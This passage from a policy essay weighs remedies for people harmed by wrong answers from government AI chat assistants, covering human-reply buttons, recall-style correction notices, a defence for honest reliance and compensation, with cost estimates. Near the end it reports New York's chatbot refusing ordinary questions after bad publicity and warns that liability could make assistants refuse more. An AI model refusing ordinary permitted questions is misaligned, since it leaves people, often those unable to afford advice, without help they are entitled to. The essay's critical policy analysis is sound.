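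In US tax cases, the button could also make penalty relief available. If an IRS employee answered a specific written question by applying the law to the facts in the chat, the reply could meet every condition for relief that the assistant's reply failed, though the taxpayer would have to wait for it before acting. The agency might respond by telling staff to write only in generalities, so the rules for the button should require staff to answer the question or clearly refuse.

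The main objection to human replies is the staff time they would take. If GOV.UK Chat took 50,000 questions a day and 1% led to a request for a human reply, officials would have to write 500 replies a day. At 15 minutes each, that is 125 hours of work, or about 18 full-time staff. At 10%, it would take about 180. The replies would also need to be good. The Trusted Professional's *IRS Chatbots Under Scrutiny After Audit Finds Accuracy and Oversight Concerns* reports that 60% of 40 IRS chat staff whose work auditors reviewed were handling several conversations at once. TIGTA warned that this could lower the quality of service and lead to someone's details being sent to the wrong person.

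**Notice to everyone who received the same error** would work like a product recall. An operator that confirms an answer was wrong could search its logs for other conversations that drew on the same passages, have staff check them, and send corrections through the app. Some people would get the correction before they had lost anything. GOV.UK Chat could do this because it links conversations to a sign-in code for 12 months. America.gov lets people ask questions without an account, so it could contact few of them, but it could post a dated list of corrected answers. The objection is privacy, and a fair compromise is to let people choose at the start of a chat whether to receive corrections.

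**No penalty for honest reliance** is the proposal with the strongest legal precedent. *Richmond* lists several statutes that protect people who relied on official advice, including one that shields employers from wage claims if they followed a written interpretation from the labour department in good faith. Blank and Osofsky proposed a similar defence for users of automated tools. It would cost little public money, because the taxpayer would still pay the tax and the van owner would still need the permit.

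People could game this relief by entering false facts, as Blank and Osofsky feared, or by asking the same question ten times and keeping the one reply that suited them. Repeated asking works much better on an LLM than on software with fixed replies. The relief should therefore apply only if the facts the user entered were true and the user had not seen a contrary official answer. A saved record would help show both, though it wouldn't include questions asked from another account.

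Relief would also treat people unequally. Two traders with identical vans and hours could both break the permit rule, and only the one who had asked the assistant would escape the fine. This seems acceptable for penalties, because they punish carelessness or defiance and the trader who asked showed neither. The unfairness is greater for someone without a smartphone who phoned a helpline and got the same wrong answer, so the protection should also cover advice given by phone or in person if the person can show what the official told them.

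**Compensation** is the most contested proposal, and in the US only Congress could authorise it for someone like Richmond. Agencies can sometimes pay for smaller mistakes. In 1996 GAO quoted official instructions that let an agency pay the extra interest an employee owed because of the agency's error, as long as it had authority to spend money for that purpose.

The case for compensation is strongest when correct advice would have led someone to a benefit that the law already gave them. The 1989 Social Security rule covers this situation, and it gives nobody more than the law intended. The case is weaker when the person wants a payment that the law forbids. If the government paid Richmond his $3,993 because he had received wrong advice, another retired welder who had earned just as much without asking for advice would still get nothing.

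Richmond's loss is also hard to measure. He earned about $7,400 more than usual that year, so he was ahead in cash before tax. His real loss was that he had worked the overtime for less than half of what he expected. The remedy in *Moffatt* put the customer in the position he would have been in without the wrong answer. Doing the same for Richmond would require estimating how many shifts he would have refused, and the award might be well under $3,993.

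Kennedy objected that liability would lead agencies to give "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and that people who can't afford a lawyer would lose most. This is a serious risk for assistants, because an operator needs only an afternoon to make one refuse more questions. New York's chatbot began refusing ordinary questions after bad publicity alone, with no liability.

Kennedy also feared an "unpredictable drain" on public funds, but an operator that tests its assistant can predict the cost. Suppose an assistant gives 50,000 answers a day and 1% of them, or 500, are dangerous. If one in ten of the users who receive those answers acts on them and loses £500, compensation would cost £6.25 million over 250 working days. Cutting the rate of dangerous answers to one in a thousand would reduce that to £625,000, giving the operator a financial reason to do so. Parliament or Congress could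 start with a capped scheme that covers only evictions, benefit deadlines and penalties. It could also require the agency to publish how often its assistant refuses questions on those subjects, so that people could see whether the scheme was making it answer fewer of them.
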